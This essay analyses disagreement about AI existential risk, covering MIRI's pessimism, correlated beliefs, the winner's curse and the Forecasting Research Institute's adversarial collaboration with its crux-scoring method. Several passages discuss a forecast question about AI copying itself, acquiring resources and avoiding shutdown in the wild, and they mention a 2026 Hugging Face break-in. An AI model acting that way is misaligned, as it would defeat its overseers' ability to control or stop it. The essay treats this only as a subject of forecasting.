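*MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a LessWrong post by someone trying to understand why MIRI is so pessimistic, suggests a common cause. The author concludes that much of MIRI's position depends on a low opinion of human competence, and argues that brilliant people do idiotic things and that organisations make some of these weaknesses worse. MIRI's leaders have occasionally said, in effect, that even if alignment turned out to be fairly easy, people would still have a very good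 chance of getting it wrong.

Anyone who believes this will expect careless developers, confused governments, an unproductive field and a poor reaction to warning signs. They are then using one judgement to answer four or five of Shulman's questions, so their answers will tend to agree. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all people have an outlook that makes them 80% likely to favour MIRI on each of six questions, and everyone else is 20% likely to. About 13% of people will then favour MIRI on all six, compared with 1.6% if everyone had an independent 50% chance of doing so on each question.

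But the premise doesn't explain why MIRI should succeed. The post describes an optimist who is sure that a good team could build a safe aircraft at the first attempt, and then the rivalries, misunderstandings and cut corners that would spoil the plan. A small team building a Friendly AI would have the same problems. A low opinion of human competence implies both greater danger and a lower chance that the team will succeed, unless the team is an exception, which Shulman doubted.

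A commenter under the post suggests another common cause: MIRI's leaders share a specific theory of how any powerful mind must work. The commenter expects many alignment researchers to be at least 80% sure of some or most of the theory's claims, but thinks MIRI's leaders are at least 95% sure of all of them. If a conclusion depends on five independent claims, 95% confidence in each makes the conclusion 77% likely, while 80% confidence makes it 33% likely. Two people who both think every claim is probably true can therefore still reach very different estimates.

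When several answers come from one premise, they amount to one piece of evidence, so someone who finds Yudkowsky persuasive on developers, governments and the wider field has not confirmed his view three times. Anyone who comes to doubt the premise should revise all of those answers together, which may change the estimate enormously.

### Who founds an institute

Suppose 6,400 unbiased people think carefully about AI risk and answer the six questions, each answer being independent of the others and equally likely to go either way. About 100 of them will find that all six answers favour setting up a small team to work on the problem. Everyone else will have at least one reason to do something different, such as waiting or joining a university. Those 100 are the most likely to found an institute, and the rest of the world then hears mostly from them. A founder's six favourable answers are therefore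 very little evidence about whether the founder is honest.

The estimate still needs correcting. Suppose that honest error makes each answer either one and a half times the true figure or two-thirds of it, with equal chances. Someone who overestimates all six answers will overestimate their product by a factor of about 11. Economists call a similar problem the "winner's curse". The highest bidder in an auction is often the person who most overestimated the prize's value, so winning is a sign of having bid too much.

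*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the standard solution, in which rational bidders expect this and bid less. A founder can do the same by asking what other well-informed people think and moving part of the way towards their view. How far to move depends on how much more the founder knows than they do, because the curse applies only to error. The paper also cites Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's estimates cannot disagree, but it notes that people rarely start from the same assumptions. Yudkowsky invoked Aumann when he complained that Shulman thought so little of his rationality.

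Selection also affects the people Shulman compared Yudkowsky with. Most of them worked at MIRI, at Bostrom's institute or close by, so they had already answered enough of the questions favourably to enter the field. Anyone whose answers were all unfavourable had probably taken up a different subject.

### Eight weeks of argument

Having many people answer the same questions helps show whether such clusters are unusual. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and asked them to find out why they disagreed, a method psychologists call adversarial collaboration. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the worried participants.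 The results appeared in 2024, and in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

All participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as extinction, or a collapse in which the population stays below one million or annual world output stays below $1 trillion for at least a million years. The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

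The two groups had plenty of chances to persuade each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that participants argued on a private forum and had a video call with someone from the other side every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. At the end, each group could accurately summarise the other's best arguments. Misunderstanding therefore can't explain much of the gap between them, unless it was a kind that a summary wouldn't reveal.

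Even the small convergence owed little to the arguments. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited a better understanding of a fact under discussion, which was how often other species had died out after humans arrived. People in other fields report more changes of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in such projects said that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and most of the others said it was complicated. But those scholars could usually test their disagreements by experiment, which nobody can do here.

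The participants' other forecasts show that clustering is common. Rosenberg and colleagues published the two groups' median probabilities for 37 forecasts, nearly all due by 2030, counting both versions of two questions. The worried group gave the higher probability on 30 of the 37 and the lower on only four. Some of its higher probabilities were for good news. It gave an 80% chance that the US government would require tests of AI systems before deployment, compared with the sceptics' 10%. It also thought it more likely that leading alignment researchers would become much less worried.

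The worried participants thought almost everything, good or bad, was more likely to happen than the sceptics did. This seems to have a common cause, a belief about how fast the world changes. That fits the explanation Ezra Karger, who helped run the study, gave in an interview. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, he found that sceptics tend to see change as gradual and the world as resilient, while worried experts expect more abrupt shifts. Yudkowsky's cluster was therefore less peculiar than Shulman thought. It is still unusual in including the belief that one's own institute is important, which a belief about the pace of change doesn't explain.

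### How to score a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of the larger dispute. Participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising ones. For each, they estimated how likely an event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated how likely each person's forecasts implied catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

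They scored every question in two ways. "Value of information" is how much one person should expect the answer to change their estimate. In the report's example, Alice gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. Her estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28% if AI did this and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. "Value of discrimination" is how much closer two people should expect the answer to bring their estimates.

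The best question for bringing the groups together concerned METR, then called ARC Evals. By the end of 2030, would METR or a similar organisation conclude that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild"? The report works through the figures for a sceptic and a worried participant whom it calls Blake and Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
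|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators reach this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The organisers took the geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds for the finding, which gives a probability of 22%. Weighting the last two gaps by 22% and 78% gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and calculate that the question would remove 5.35% of it.

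Yael and Blake are expected to converge only because a positive finding probably won't happen, and its absence would reassure Yael. If it did happen, it would alarm Yael and barely affect Blake, so they would end up further apart.

### Why the best question closes so little of the gap

Yael can't expect the answer to lower her estimate on average. She gives a 31.5% chance that it will raise her estimate to 30.5% and a 68.5% chance that it will lower it to 19.4%. The weighted average of these is 22.9%, which is her current estimate. This is true of any consistent forecaster, because someone who expected to become less worried should already be less worried.

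The expected narrowing comes entirely from the difference between Yael's forecast of the finding and Blake's. The combined forecast makes the finding nine percentage points less likely than Yael thinks. Her estimate differs by 11 points depending on the answer, so the combined forecast shifts her expected estimate by 9% of 11, or about one point. A question should therefore bring two people's estimates closer only if they disagree about what the answer will be and the answer also matters a great deal to their estimates.

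The report describes an almost perfect case of a disagreement that depends on one question. One person gives a 1% chance of extinction and another gives 40%, but they agree that extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, so their disagreement will disappear in 2030.

Few of the real questions both divided the groups and would change their estimates much. The groups disagreed most about compulsory testing in the United States, with one putting its chance at 80% and the other at 10%, but neither outcome would change the median participant's estimate in either group. A theoretical solution to alignment would cut the worried group's median estimate from 25% to 2% and leave the median sceptic's unchanged, but both groups gave such a solution a 5% chance.

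The sceptics' very low estimates also limit how much they can expect those estimates to rise. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, because a higher chance would imply a higher estimate today. If METR or another evaluator did reach the alarming conclusion, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to only 1%.

There may be better questions that nobody thought of. Several surprises together could also change minds more than any one of them, but the organisers asked about events one at a time, so they don't know how people would react to a combination. Either side could still turn out to be right in the 70 years after 2030.

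Some answers would widen the gap between the groups. The question that would widen it most was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, would say by 2030 that their estimates of the chance of catastrophe had halved. A worried participant called Riley would lower their own estimate from 30% to 15% if the researchers said so, and raise it to about 34% if they didn't. The sceptic paired with Riley wouldn't change their estimate either way. Both thought a halving unlikely, so the most likely result is that Riley becomes more worried and the sceptic doesn't.

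For each group, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the alignment researchers' opinions would not change their minds at all in response, though the worried group would give some weight to the superforecasters' opinions. Trusting your own side is reasonable if you think it reasons better, but it means that a group will accept new evidence only after the people it trusts have accepted it. This may also be why Shulman and Yudkowsky could not agree on a jury.

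### What the long-run disagreement is about

The study identified four long-run questions behind the gap. Most of them match Shulman's list from ten years earlier:

| What the groups disagreed about | Nearest question on Shulman's list |
|---|---|
| How long AI will take to far exceed people in every relevant field | How hard is AGI? |
| How often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to extinction | How hard is Friendly AI? |
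| Whether killing everyone will remain difficult for an advanced AI | None |
| How well society will respond to the danger | How competent are developers and governments, and how will people react to signs? |

Shulman's questions about productivity have no counterpart because participants were estimating the danger, not anybody's chance of averting it.

The sceptics and the worried participants agreed on part of the first question. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median worried participant gave 88%. This forecast is close to Carlsmith's first premise, so that premise explains almost none of the 167-fold gap between the groups' final estimates. But when the organisers asked in what year AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future, the median answer was 2045 among the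 worried participants and 2450 among the sceptics. Sceptics expected that many tasks would still need people, that robotics would progress slowly, and that people might decide not to use the most powerful systems.

Some sceptics thought that people in remote places would survive almost anything, so the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years as well as about extinction. The worried group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, a ratio of 32, compared with 167 for extinction. Doubts about whether AI would kill every last person therefore explain part of the disagreement, but not most of it. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected to its emphasis on extinction because he agreed with the worried group about most outcomes but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad future. If AI permanently took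 control and kept a few billion people alive, Carlsmith would count that as a catastrophe, but under the study's definition it might not be one.

Over a much longer period, the two groups nearly agree. The organisers listed several bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a collapse in how people rate their own lives. The median forecasts that at least one would happen were:

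| Period | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The periods don't add up to the totals because each figure is a separate median.)

This agreement is less comforting than usual, and less solid. Nobody has a track record with forecasts as distant as the year 3000, and most of the evidence that superforecasters are accurate comes from questions settled within two years. The two groups also had different outcomes in mind. The sceptics put the chance of AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 at 0.02%, while the other group put it at 12%. The sceptics were slightly more worried than the other group that misuse of AI would make people miserable.

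Still, the table shifts the argument to when disaster might happen. A sceptic who sees a 30% chance of disaster, mostly after 2100, has no reason to dismiss AI safety as a subject. Such a person would have found Shulman's case for building capacity first the most persuasive advice to a donor in 2013.

The worried group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI well enough to profit from it. Two people can therefore give the same answer to one of Shulman's questions and use it to support opposite conclusions.

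### Doubts about long arguments

Both groups knew that a long list of conditions makes any outcome look unlikely, and each applied this to the other's prediction. Sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100. Yael listed this among their best arguments as "Extinction looks conjunctive", then gave the worried side's reply, "Non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

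More broadly, the sceptics didn't trust theoretical arguments with many steps as a way to forecast anything, and wanted to see AI systems actually do dangerous things. Stella, a worried participant, summarised their case as being that arguments for the danger often rely on vague concepts such as "intelligence" and long chains of reasoning without direct evidence at any step, and that arguments of this type have often been wrong. The same objection applies to hopeful arguments. Shulman's plan for AI labour had several untested steps, and so does any estimate built from his list.

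People don't even agree on how many steps there are. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* lists only three in MIRI's argument: people will build AI that is better than humans and pursues goals by itself, those goals won't match ours closely enough, and some kind of disaster will result. The author complains that even well-informed people think the argument has many more parts. But as Carlsmith warned, a short list can hide conditions. In this one, "closely enough" covers most of what Shulman, Christiano and Wei Dai were arguing about.

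### What has already happened

The questions due by 2030 were meant to show which group understood AI better, and a few have begun to do so. One was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems. The median worried participant gave this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%. The proofs of 2026 would satisfy any ordinary reading of the question, so the sceptics' forecast was better. But both groups had said in advance that the result would hardly change their estimates of catastrophe. The worried group's median estimate was 20% if AI solved such problems and 23.75% if it didn't, while the sceptics' was 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't.

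An earlier tournament run by the same institute favours the worried side. Superforecasters there expected AI to win its first gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, so the superforecasters' date was ten years too late and the experts' date was five years too late. Both forecasts were about mathematics, which neither group thought was closely connected to the danger.

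The question about evaluators is still open, though it looks less hypothetical than in 2023. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 came uncomfortably close to acquiring resources in the wild. But the question requires an evaluator to conclude that a model can do all three things, including copying itself. On LessWrong, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought one of the detailed criteria was much harder than the others. He wrote that meeting it would take a team of human engineers if the model needed specialised hardware and servers. The question could therefore resolve as "no" in 2030 even if AI had become very dangerous in other ways, and Yael would be reassured only because of how the question was worded.

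The alignment researchers' question is also open. Christiano and Soares are both still alarmed, and unless one of them changes his mind, the answer can be "yes" only if all three of the others halve their estimates. The White House accord is voluntary, so federal law still doesn't require companies to test AI systems before releasing them. The worried group's 80% forecast has four years left to come true.

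### How much the wording matters

All of these comparisons assume that people who give the same number mean the same thing. The first results from the institute's larger panel of AI experts, published in November 2025, showed how easily this assumption can fail. The institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked the experts what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the institute first reported this expected share as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

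Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote might give that candidate an 80% chance of winning the election. An expert might likewise be certain that progress will be ambiguous and that a quarter of the panel will call it rapid. The institute corrected its report in December 2025.

Another complaint was that even the slow description assumed a great deal of progress. In it, AI would do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots would make coffee. One critic thought this was close to AGI, while one of the report's authors said some people on the panel believed AI had already reached that level. The description also assumed that genuine scientific breakthroughs would still come almost entirely from human-run laboratories in 2030, but within a year AI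 had made that assumption outdated, at least in mathematics.

Estimates can also depend heavily on the format in which people answer. In another survey by the institute, people put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. That is a 750,000-fold difference, larger than the 167-fold gap that remained between the worried group and the sceptics after eight weeks. People who spend dozens of hours on a forecast are probably harder to sway, but nobody asked the 22 participants to repeat their estimates in the other format.
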